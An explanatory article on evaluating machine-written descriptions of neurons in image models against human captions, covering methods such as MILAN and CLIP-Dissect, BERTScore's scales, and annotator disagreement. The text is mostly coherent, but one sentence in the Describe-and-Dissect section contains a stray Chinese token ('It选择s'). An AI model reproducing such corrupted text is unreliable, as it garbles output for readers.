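# Agreement between automated and human labels for vision neurons

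## Vision neurons, their automatic descriptions, and the three ways to compare them with people

An image model is a neural network that computes something from a picture, such as the name of the object in it. It contains thousands of small components called neurons, or units, each of which outputs high numbers for some pictures and low numbers for others. Since 2017, researchers have built programs that summarise this behaviour in a short text for each unit, such as "dog faces" or "splashes of water", called its description or label. To check how good the descriptions are, researchers compare them with what people say about the same units.

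Researchers use these descriptions to audit and edit models. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used machine-written descriptions to find units that respond to human faces in models trained on pictures with the faces blurred out. They also used the descriptions to find units that respond to printed text, then deleted those units to make a classifier harder to mislead. If the descriptions are wrong, such an audit misses units that respond to faces, and such an edit deletes the wrong units.

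### Units, activations and top images

Most of the models in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and then across the output of earlier filters. A unit in such a network is one channel, the output of one filter at every position. For each picture, this output is a grid of numbers called the activation map, with high values where the picture matches the filter. Many methods average the map to get one number per picture. In vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, researchers often take a single number per unit from the start. In both cases, this number is called the unit's activation on that picture.

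Researchers can't read a unit's role directly from the network's weights, so they run a large collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the model and record how each unit responds. A common choice is the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. This produces a list of 50,000 activations for each unit, which a description is meant to summarize in words.

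Inspecting 50,000 images for every unit is impractical, so most work starts with the images that activate the unit most strongly. Hernandez and colleagues define a unit's exemplar set as all the inputs that activate it above a threshold. In practice, they keep the 15 images with the highest activations and highlight the regions of each where the activation exceeds the unit's 0.99 quantile (the value that only 1% of its activations exceed). These 15 highlighted images are the unit's top images.

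Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the images that activate it most strongly. They set each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. The top 15 images accounted on average for 0.258% of a unit's total effect. That is eight or nine times their share of the dataset, so strong activations matter more than ordinary ones, but nearly all of the effect comes from other images. The top tenth of the images accounted for only about 31% of the total effect.

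This is harmless when the lower activations are fainter cases of the same thing. Neuron 140 in the last block of ResNet-50, for example, responds to birds at all activation levels, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. But neuron 136 in the same block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) link such mixtures to superposition. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains superposition as a way for a network to store more concepts than it has units. The network spreads each concept over a combination of units, so each unit contributes to several concepts. That survey covers language models, but the difficulty is the same for images, where one short phrase may not be enough to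 describe a unit.

### How programs write the descriptions

The oldest family of methods matches units to concepts that people have already outlined in pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a dataset that labels the pixels that belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The method keeps the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and measures their overlap with each concept's outline by intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The unit gets the name of the concept with the largest overlap, provided the overlap is above 0.04. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary cannot get the right name.

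Captioning methods write free text about the top images instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, learns from MILANNOTATIONS, a set of descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units. Among candidate captions d for a unit's exemplar set E, it picks the one that maximizes log p(d | E) − λ log p(d). The first term is high when a person would be likely to write d about these regions. The second penalizes phrases that people write about any unit, which steers the program away from vague answers, and λ (0.2 in the experiments) sets the strength of the penalty.

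*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that needs no training data of its own. An existing model captions each top image, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the program runs these through the network. It选择s a candidate whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble the original top images. The generated pictures help separate what the unit responds to from whatever else was in the top images.

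Another family of methods uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a text fits an image. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) score every probe image against every entry in a list of concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. They then label each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Their preferred matching rule gives the most weight to images that activate the unit strongly. The program takes only about four minutes to label all the units in five layers of ResNet-50.

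The same two researchers' later method, Linear Explanations, fits the whole range of activations instead. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, estimates the probability that each concept is present in each image, and a regression then looks for a few concepts whose weighted sum predicts the unit's activation. The output is a small formula, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which suits polysemantic units better than a single word does. (The method can also use human class labels in place of SigLIP's estimates.)

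*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which uses the class labels that a dataset already has. It treats the unit as a detector and finds the class that the unit detects best. The score is the probability that a random image from the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside the class, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. INVERT can join classes with AND, OR and NOT, and it tests whether a match is statistically significant. Like Network Dissection, it can only use concepts that somebody has labeled.

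The newest approach uses an agent. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) is a language model with tools for viewing a unit's top images, generating new pictures, editing existing ones, and running any of them through the network to see how the unit reacts. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version of MAIA's instructions under which the model writes small experiments as code, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and revises its hypotheses after each result. It gives a description and a short label once it is confident, and must conclude after 25 rounds. MAIA could in principle edit the skier out of a picture and find that a unit for "skiing" also fires for bare snow. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid roughly $65 to have MAIA describe 100 units of ResNet-50, and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer.

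### Why people became the reference

These programs often give different labels for the same unit, so we need a way to choose between them. For a few units, the correct label is known. The final layer of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 units, one per class, and each is trained to respond to its own class, so the correct label for the sea lion unit is "sea lion".

Bykov and colleagues used this to test INVERT against Network Dissection. On the output units of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, INVERT found the correct class 73.2% of the time and Network Dissection 19.2%. Much of that gap probably comes from vocabulary, since INVERT chose from the ImageNet classes themselves, while Network Dissection chose from Broden's labels, which lack many of those classes, especially animal species. Oikarinen and Weng made a fairer comparison on a network that classifies scenes. They tested only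 the 267 of 365 output units whose class name appears in Broden, and gave CLIP-Dissect the same word list as Network Dissection. Even with the right answer on the list, CLIP-Dissect was correct for only 58% of these units and Network Dissection for 44%.

But output units need a description least. Researchers want to understand the hidden units, which make up the rest of the network and have no named role assigned by training. A program that does well on output units may do badly on a hidden unit that responds to a texture nobody has a word for. Hidden units have no correct labels to check a description against, so researchers rely on human judgement instead.

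Human judgment also matters in principle, because a description is supposed to tell a person what a unit does. Whether that person thinks it fits is therefore part of what makes it good. Bau and colleagues define a unit as interpretable to the extent that it aligns with concepts humans recognise. Even automatic checks depend on people. When Oikarinen and Weng had SigLIP predict a unit's activations from its description alone, they required the predictions to resemble a human's and calibrated the model on ImageNet's human-made labels.

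People judge a unit only from pictures, sometimes with highlights, so they have no special access to it. Their answers depend heavily on which pictures they see and what task the researcher gives them.

### Three things to ask a person

Researchers have asked people to do three things: write a caption for a unit's top images, rate the machine's text against those images, or mark which individual images contain the concept the text names. All three tasks concern what makes a unit fire. Finding out how the unit's activity affects the model's output requires experiments on the network itself.

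An invented unit, modelled loosely on neuron 136, shows how much the three can differ. Its top 15 images all show skiers on a slope, with their legs, skis and the surrounding snow highlighted. The unit is clearly active on 1,000 of the 50,000 probe images. Of these, 200 show skiing, 300 show other snowy scenes, and 500 show huskies and similar dogs, many of them on grass. A program given the top images labels the unit "skiing".

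In the caption comparison, people describe a unit without seeing the program's description. Hernandez and colleagues showed each unit's top images to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to describe what the highlighted regions had in common. The comparison treats the human descriptions as correct and scores the program's description by its similarity to them, using BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Suppose the three workers write "snow", "legs on white ground" and "snowy slope". "Skiing" shares no word with any of them and gets only partial credit for being related, so it scores poorly, even though all three workers might well have accepted it if asked.

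In rating, people judge whether the machine's description fits the images, and their verdict is treated as the truth. In the study by Bau and colleagues, people saw 15 image patches and a phrase, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. Later studies have also used graded scores, or had people choose the best of several descriptions. Differences in wording no longer matter much, because people can approve a phrase they would never have written. "Skiing" passes because every picture shows it, and the rater has no way of knowing about the dogs. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues argue that such ratings measure only recall, here the share of the unit's strongest images that contain the concept.

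In marking, people judge whether a concept is present in each image, not whether the description fits the unit. In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the same work, people see a description and 15 images and select the images that contain the concept. The images come from across the probe dataset, not only from those that activate the unit most. The ground truth is whether the concept is present in each image, and the researchers compute how closely people's marks follow the unit's activations (the correlation score). People need no knowledge of neurons to do this. For the invented unit, they would find no skiing in 800 of the 1,000 images that activate it, so "skiing" would score as a weak description.

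So the same word scores poorly against captions because of its wording, well under rating, and poorly under marking because of everything it leaves out. Suppose another program returns "snow or a husky". If the unit fires for most of the snow and most of the huskies in the dataset, this description is far better and would score higher under marking. But a rater who looks at 15 pictures of skiers would see no dog and could reasonably mark it down. In the caption comparison, "snow" would raise its score but "husky" would not, because no dog appeared in the pictures that the caption writers saw.

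## Scoring machine descriptions against captions that people wrote

The main source of human captions for units is MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset Hernandez and colleagues used to train MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Ordinary caption datasets didn't suit them because each caption describes the whole scene in one photograph. A unit's caption has to describe what the highlighted regions of its top images share, which may be an object, a colour, a texture or a position, such as the top edge of something.

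### Collecting the captions

The dataset covers about 20,000 units from seven networks. Six are pairs of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and BigGAN, with one copy in each pair trained on the objects in ImageNet and the other on the scenes in Places365. AlexNet and ResNet-152 are classifiers, while BigGAN generates pictures. The seventh network is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. The BigGANs supply 8,736 units, the ResNets 7,808, the AlexNets 2,528 and DINO 1,200. Over 40% of the captions therefore describe units in picture generators, although most later work on unit descriptions concerns classifiers.

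Three Mechanical Turk workers captioned each unit, for a total of about 60,000 captions. Hernandez and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. Workers also had to pass a short test by picking the best caption for each of two units from another network. The instruction read: "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." The researchers added that the regions might show one thing or several, and asked workers not to mention the highlighting. Each caption took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, or about $9.60 an hour.

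Thirty seconds for 15 images is two seconds per image, and the captions are short, averaging 4.5 words. The instruction also shaped the answers, because it asked workers to summarise what they saw rather than identify a property that might make a unit respond. For one unit in AlexNet's fifth layer, the human caption is "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". That's a fair answer to the question, but it is hard for a program to match and doesn't help much in predicting which other images would activate the unit.

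People can also agree about a unit but write very different captions. For a unit in AlexNet's third layer, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could easily have been describing the same thin lines, yet the only content word any two captions share is "lines". Any method of scoring machine descriptions has to account for such differences in wording.

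### BERTScore, step by step

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues proposed in *BERTScore* (2019) as a general way to compare machine-generated text with a reference text.

A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa first turns each token (a word or part of a word) in both texts into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different embedding next to "river" than next to "loan". The program then computes the cosine similarity between the embedding of every token in the machine's text and that of every token in the human's text. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

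Next comes greedy matching, in which each token takes its most similar partner in the other text, even if another token has already taken that partner. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between token i of the machine's text, which has m tokens, and token j of the human's text, which has n. The formulas, as *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) sets them out for a study of air quality reports, are:

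- Precision: P = (1/m) × the sum over i of the largest s(i, j) for that i
- Recall: R = (1/n) × the sum over j of the largest s(i, j) for that j
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is low when the machine's description contains words with no counterpart in the human caption, and recall is low when the caption contains words missing from the description. Most papers report F1, which combines the two.

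For one unit in DINO, MILAN produced "human hands" and a worker wrote "hands of a person". Suppose the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | hands | of | a | person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **human** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **hands** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best match for "human" is "person" at 0.8, and the best match for "hands" is "hands" at 0.9, so precision is 0.85. In the other direction, the best matches are 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so recall is 0.625. F1 is then 0.72. The similarity between "human" and "person" raises the score, whereas a count of shared words would miss it. But F1 is still more than a quarter below a perfect score of 1, even though the two phrases mean the same thing, mostly because the machine's phrase has no close match for "of" and "a".

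Extra detail can also lower a description's score. For one BigGAN unit, the human caption is "noses" and MILAN's is "dog noses". If all the highlighted noses belong to dogs, MILAN's description is better, but "dog" has no close match in the human caption, so it lowers the precision.

### Why 0.85 can be a poor score and 0.38 a good one

BERTScore comes in two versions with very different scales. *BERTScore* recommends RoBERTa-large for English text. RoBERTa's embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. According to the BERTScore software's release notes, copied on PyUp, good and bad texts get very similar scores with RoBERTa, although the better text still tends to score higher.

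The software can therefore rescale scores as (raw score − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is roughly the score that unrelated sentences get. Unrelated sentences then score about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the same pair of files scores 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it, which implies b ≈ 0.83. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.85 becomes about 0.11, and a rescaled score of 0.38 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.90.

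Hernandez and colleagues probably rescaled their scores. They don't mention doing so, but some of the scores are as low as 0.01, which is hard to explain otherwise. Bai and colleagues, who introduced Describe-and-Dissect, report evidently raw scores between 0.82 and 0.86 on the same kind of task. This difference in scale could mislead a reader comparing the two papers into thinking that descriptions had more than doubled in quality.

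Converting one scale to the other doesn't make scores fully comparable, because the baseline depends on the language model. Scores also depend on how the three human captions are used. If given all three, the software scores a text against the closest one, which produces higher numbers than averaging over them. So it's safe to compare BERTScores within one table, but not between papers unless all these choices match.

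### Comparing whole phrases

A simpler measure embeds each text as a whole and takes the cosine between the two embeddings. Feldhus and Kopf describe this as a straightforward check for cases where researchers know the right concept or can easily label it. The measure does not match individual words, so word order and phrasing matter less.

The result depends on which model makes the embeddings. Bai and colleagues used the text half of CLIP and a language model called MPNet. CLIP learned to place a caption close to the picture it belongs to, so two phrases get similar embeddings if they would suit similar pictures. MPNet was trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The models also score on different scales. In Bai and colleagues' comparisons with human captions, cosines average between 0.73 and 0.80 for CLIP and between 0.08 and 0.25 for MPNet.

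### What MILAN and DeViL scored

To test MILAN on a network outside its training data, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the captions for the other six networks and compared its descriptions of the seventh with the human captions. They ran three other methods on the same units: Network Dissection; Compositional Explanations, a method by Mu and Andreas that labels a unit with a logical formula of up to three concepts; and MILAN without its penalty for phrases that people write about any unit, which makes it an ordinary captioning program.

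| Network held out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN without penalty | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scores highest on all four networks, but it has an advantage because it was trained on captions from the same pool of workers who wrote the reference captions. Its descriptions use their vocabulary and phrasing, such as "the edges of objects", while Network Dissection can only output a word from a fixed list.

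The scores for Compositional Explanations are about what unrelated sentences would get, which probably understates the method's quality. It searches for formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, and people on Mechanical Turk don't write captions that way. Hernandez and colleagues point to its smaller vocabulary and its long formulas, which lower precision. A formula that names the right object and two others is penalized for both extra terms. Compositional Explanations may well be worse than Network Dissection, but the gap of 0.19 to 0.24 in BERTScore is probably partly due to the difference in style.

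Hernandez and colleagues also ran 13 tests of how well MILAN generalises. When they trained it on 90% of the units in one network and tested it on the rest, it scored between 0.28 (ResNet-152 on Places365) and 0.52 (BigGAN on Places365). It scored 0.34 when trained on convolutional networks and tested on the vision transformer. The lowest score, 0.27, came from training on image generators and testing on classifiers; the reverse scored 0.34.

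Part of this variation may come from how repetitive the descriptions are. Among the networks trained on Places365, MILAN scored 0.47 on AlexNet, where it used 46 different words to describe 137 test units, and 0.28 on ResNet-152, where it used 376 different words for 390 units. People also used a smaller vocabulary for that AlexNet, so its units may be easier to describe. But a program can score well by repeating a few safe phrases. Across all 13 tests, MILAN used about 1,000 different words in 51,585 descriptions, while the human captions used 4,600.

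Hernandez and colleagues call these experiments a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful for interpreting networks, but later researchers treated the scores as a benchmark to beat. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) introduced DeViL, a method that translates a vision model's internal features into a prompt for an existing language model, which writes the description. They trained it on MILANNOTATIONS and repeated the 13 tests. DeViL averaged 0.382, compared with 0.381 for ClipCap, an image captioning program trained on the same data, and 0.362 for MILAN.

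Dani and colleagues present DeViL as the new state of the art, while granting that the margins are small. Against ClipCap, DeViL scores higher on five tests, lower on four and the same on four. They argue that small differences in BERTScore can still give a reliable ranking, and point to other measures on which DeViL's lead is larger. On CIDEr, for example, which counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones, DeViL scores 33.7 and ClipCap 25.1. This shows that DeViL's wording is closer to the workers' wording, but it is less clear that its descriptions are more accurate. For one unit, DeViL generated "hands and arms" where the human captions mention only hands. A comparison with the captions counts the mention of arms against DeViL, although Dani and colleagues note that arms are also visible in the highlighted regions.

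### One word for every unit

None of these tables includes a baseline that gives every unit the same description. Bai and colleagues tested such a baseline, and it beat every other method they tried.

They started from ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and picked 103 units at random from those they considered "reliable". A unit counted as reliable if two of its three human captions had a CLIP cosine above 0.81. They then compared the captions with descriptions from Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect and a version of MILAN trained on the Places365 networks. They also scored the single word "depiction" as the description of all 103 units. The averages over four layers were:

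| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | 0.7864 |
| MPNet cosine | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | 0.2496 |
| BERTScore | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | 0.8541 |

The ranking of the three real methods depends on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect comes first and CLIP-Dissect last on CLIP cosine and BERTScore, and on MPNet cosine the order is exactly reversed. A researcher could defend either method as the best by choosing the measure. (Mechanical Turk workers preferred Describe-and-Dissect when Bai and colleagues asked them directly.)

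The word "depiction" scores highest overall on all three measures and comes first in 10 of the 12 combinations of layer and measure, although it contains no information about any unit. On the first layer, its BERTScore is 0.8513, compared with 0.8426 for MILAN, 0.8395 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.8282 for CLIP-Dissect. The two exceptions are on the fourth layer, where Describe-and-Dissect leads by 0.8539 to 0.8475 on BERTScore and very slightly on CLIP cosine. On MPNet cosine and BERTScore, "depiction" is closer to the human captions on average than they are to one another.

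The geometry of embeddings may explain why generic descriptions can score well against human captions. The captions are all short English phrases about pictures, so their embeddings share a direction. The embedding of a generic word points mostly in this direction, which makes it moderately similar to every caption. The embedding of a specific description points partly elsewhere, which increases its similarity to a human caption only if that caption is specific in the same way.

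If every caption and every machine description has a cosine of 0.8 with the common direction, a word that points exactly in that direction scores 0.8 on every unit. A specific description gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from the common part, plus 0.36 × r from the rest, where r is the cosine between the specific parts of the description and the caption. It scores higher than the common word only if r is above 0.44. A description of a different aspect of the same images might have an r of 0.3. It would then score about 0.75, which is lower than the score of a word that gives no information about the unit.

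### Are the captions at fault, or the measures?

Bai and colleagues blame the captions, arguing that the three people who captioned a unit often disagree, so the safest description is one vaguely similar to all the captions. They conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable to rank methods. Another of their experiments supports this. It uses the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, where the right answer is the class name, so there's no noise from annotators. Describe-and-Dissect beats MILAN on all three measures, and the gap on MPNet cosine is wide, at 0.459 to 0.279.

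But the measures can disagree with each other. On the same output units, the two methods' BERTScores are 0.829 and 0.821, so a difference that is large on another measure nearly disappears. In a smaller test on 26 output units, Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language model inside Describe-and-Dissect, with LLaMA2. MPNet cosine rose from 0.140 to 0.473, while BERTScore fell from 0.817 to 0.811. The paper's text describes this as an improvement on all metrics, which doesn't match its BERTScore figures. The sample is small, but the references were correct class names, so noisy captions can't explain the disagreement.

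The selection of reliable units has the same weakness. Two people's captions passed if their CLIP cosine was above 0.81, but the uninformative word "depiction" averages 0.79 against all captions and 0.80 on the second layer. So some of the 103 units probably have captions with little in common beyond being short phrases about pictures.

There's also evidence that BERTScore measures more than how generic a description is. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, MILAN's penalty for stock phrases raised its score on all four networks, by between 0.01 and 0.08. The penalty should have lowered the score if BERTScore favoured only generic answers. So more specific descriptions can be closer to the human captions, at least when the program has learned from captions of the same kind.

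Bai and colleagues' result means that a score of 0.38 alone doesn't show how well MILAN describes individual units. The score would have to be compared with that of the best constant answer, which neither Hernandez and colleagues' table nor Dani and colleagues' includes. The result doesn't prove that "depiction" would beat MILAN in the original tables, because Bai and colleagues used a different version of MILAN and a small sample of units from one network.

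### Making the constant answer lose

A measure is informative about units only if a description scores better with the unit it was written for than with other units. A constant description, which is the same for every unit, can't do this.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle. Score each description against the captions of its own unit, then against the captions of every unit in the test, and subtract the average of the second from the first. If S(d, H) is the similarity between description d and captions H, the corrected score for unit i is

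S(dᵢ, Hᵢ) − the average over all units j of S(dᵢ, Hⱼ).

If every unit gets the same description, the first term averaged over all units equals the second, so the corrected score averages exactly zero, whatever the word. "Depiction" would lose its advantage, and so would any stock phrase to the extent that it fits all units equally. A description that scores 0.75 with its own unit and 0.65 with the others would beat one that scores 0.79 with every unit.

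Rescaling BERTScore subtracts the same baseline from every score and stretches the result, so the order of the methods stays the same and "depiction" still comes first. To change the order, the correction has to depend on the description. MILAN's penalty applies a version of this idea when generating descriptions, but MILAN's evaluation has no such term.

Another option is a matching task, in which the measure compares one description with the captions of 100 units. The score is how often the right unit ranks first. Using the same description for every unit scores 1 in 100. Scores from different measures, such as CLIP cosine and BERTScore, can be compared because chance is the same for each.

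Neither remedy can fix bad captions. If a worker named something that has little to do with the unit, a correct description would match that unit's caption no better than it matches other units' captions, and the corrected score would be near zero for good and bad programs alike. That is still better than the raw score, because researchers can see from a result near zero that the test can't separate the programs, whereas they could mistake a raw BERTScore of 0.85 for success.

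Bai and colleagues ran one experiment in which a method could not score well by giving every unit the same description. They looked for units in ResNet-50 that could detect classes from other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. For each class, they chose the unit whose description was closest to the class name, then measured how well its activation separated pictures of that class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When several units tied, they averaged the results, so a method that described every unit as "depiction" would receive the average over the whole layer, which should be close to 0.5. Units chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions scored 0.70 to 0.74 on three datasets, and those chosen using MILAN's scored 0.59 to 0.65. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN did worse because its descriptions are too generic to single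 out a unit.

### From matching captions to asking a model

Researchers still compare machine descriptions with reference texts. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey lists four studies from 2023 to 2025 that use cosine similarity to evaluate descriptions of language model components, some of them only as a sanity check. The survey also recommends building a benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions. Better references would remove much of the noise in MILANNOTATIONS, but the benchmark would still need a measure that gives uninformative phrases low scores.

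In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) replace human captions with a test of whether a label predicts activations. They argue that neither BERTScore nor CLIP similarity guarantees that a label captures what a component responds to. They study components of vision models other than single units, mainly features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. GPT-4.1, a model that can read images, gets the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and decides whether the label applies to each one. The score depends on how well its decisions match the activations.

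This avoids the problem of wording, because "human hands" and "hands of a person" should lead to the same decisions. If the score is accuracy, it also puts the constant answer at chance, because GPT-4.1 would presumably find a "depiction" in all 200 images and be right about half of them. With F1, the result depends on the calculation. If F1 is calculated only for the active class, a label that applies to everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If it is averaged over the active and inactive classes, the same label gets 0.33. Meissen and colleagues' best labels average between 67% and 71% F1 on their three datasets, which is barely above such a label under the first calculation and well above it under the second.

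Meissen and colleagues also tested whether the correct label scores highest, which nobody can test for hidden units in MILANNOTATIONS. They trained detectors for facial attributes with known names, such as glasses, and scored the true names alongside machine-written labels. As one would hope, the true names scored higher, but the differences were small. The true names got 88.2%, and the machine-written labels got 85.2% to 87.5%, depending on how the researchers chose the example images.

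The weak point is that GPT-4.1 both writes the labels and decides where they apply in the main experiments, so a label could score well even if a person reading it would pick out different images. Feldhus and Kopf raise a similar worry about language models that predict activations from a description. They note that a high score may reflect the predictor's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

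## How much annotators disagree, and whether that sets a ceiling

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes three workers' captions for the top images of unit 1335 in the last block of ResNet-152: "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". No two captions share a content word, so a description that closely matches one will probably match the other two badly.

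It seems unreasonable to expect a program to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so disagreement like this appears to set a ceiling. This affects how to read a low score. A BERTScore of 0.35 looks poor if the best possible score is 1, but excellent if the best possible is 0.4.

### Why three people write three captions

One possible cause is careless work. The workers spent about 30 seconds on each unit, and one who looked at only the first few images might have written "brown snakes" and missed the chains and poles further down.

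But three careful people could also have written these captions. Snakes, chains and poles are all long, thin objects. Perhaps one worker listed what was in the pictures, another named the property the objects share, and the third named the most striking example. If so, the captions differ only in how much detail they give. The same thing happened with a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, which workers captioned "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs".

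Sometimes only the wording differs. For a BigGAN unit, one worker wrote "antique cars" and another "carriages and old cars".

Finally, the unit may respond to many unrelated things. A caption of four or five words has to leave some out, and each worker may choose differently. But workers don't always disagree about mixed units. Three workers described unit 170 in the third block of the ResNet-152 trained on Places365 as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". The unit seems to respond to at least two unrelated things, yet all three mentioned the shirts and two mentioned the trees.

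Of these causes, only carelessness makes a caption wrong. The similarity measure should give a high score to captions that differ only in wording. When captions differ only in level of detail, they are all correct, and a program that produces any one of them has described the unit correctly. The ceiling argument assumes that all disagreement is error, so it is weak if much of the disagreement comes from wording and detail.

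Hernandez and colleagues report the average agreement for each network, which doesn't separate the causes of disagreement. A researcher could separate them by showing each worker the other two captions and asking whether those fit the images too. If the workers accept each other's captions, the captions probably differ in wording or detail. Giving some workers the same unit again a few weeks later would help identify careless work, because a worker who guessed is unlikely to make the same guess twice.

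### Agreement on each network

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with BERTScore, which they also used to score MILAN. The table shows this agreement next to the scores of MILAN and Network Dissection against the human captions, for the four networks on which they compared the two methods.

| Network | Person and person | Network Dissection and people | MILAN and people |
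|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.26 | – | – |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 0.24 | – | – |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.23 | – | – |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Agreement between annotators ranges from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks, which is low if unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Workers from the same marketplace captioned all seven networks for the same pay and with the same instructions, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the variation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some networks have clearer top images than others.

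Their word counts are consistent with this. Adjectives make up 18% to 27% of the words in the captions for the AlexNet trained on Places365, depending on the layer, but only 6% to 11% for the ResNet-152 trained on the same scenes. Many of the AlexNet units seem to respond to simple visual properties such as colour, and there are few ways to word a caption like "red objects". Captions for the ResNet-152 are also a little longer, so they contain more words that might not match. Carelessness could still contribute, since rushing hurts a worker's captions more on hard units than on easy ones.

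MILAN scores 0.10 to 0.14 above the supposed ceiling on all four networks. In a separate test on DINO, it scored 0.34, while agreement between people was 0.23. Network Dissection scores about the same as people, averaging 0.23 across the four networks compared with 0.225 for people. It scores lower than people on the two AlexNets and higher on the two ResNets.

That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling. Network Dissection can only choose a word from a fixed list, and that word is unlikely to describe a unit as well as a person could. More likely, the agreement between two people's captions is a poor measure of how well anyone could do. This explanation fits a result from Bai and colleagues, who found that answering "depiction" for every unit scored higher against the human captions than any real method did. A text can therefore do relatively well on this measure without describing the unit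 at all.

### How a program can score higher than a person

A program may get more chances than a person to match a human caption. The BERTScore software that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues released counts only the closest reference when it receives several. If Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN this way against all three human captions, but compared people's captions in pairs, MILAN had three chances to match while each person had one.

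Using the highest of a text's similarities to the three captions could raise its score a lot. The highest of three independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If a text's similarity to different captions of the same unit averaged 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.17, the highest of the three would average about 0.35. That is MILAN's score on the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, where people's agreement is 0.21. The real advantage would be smaller, because one text's similarities to the three captions tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over the captions would give no advantage. Hernandez and colleagues don't state how they combined the three captions, or whether they used the same rule for people, so the size of this effect is unknown.

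MILAN also learns to write typical captions. It trains on tens of thousands of captions by many workers, and one worker's habits mostly don't recur in the captions of others, so it picks up the kind of phrase that many workers would use. For example, it describes one unit as "long, thin objects", exactly as one of the workers did for unit 1335. When researchers compare two people's captions, the personal quirks in both lower the score, but when they compare MILAN's caption with a person's, only the person's quirks do.

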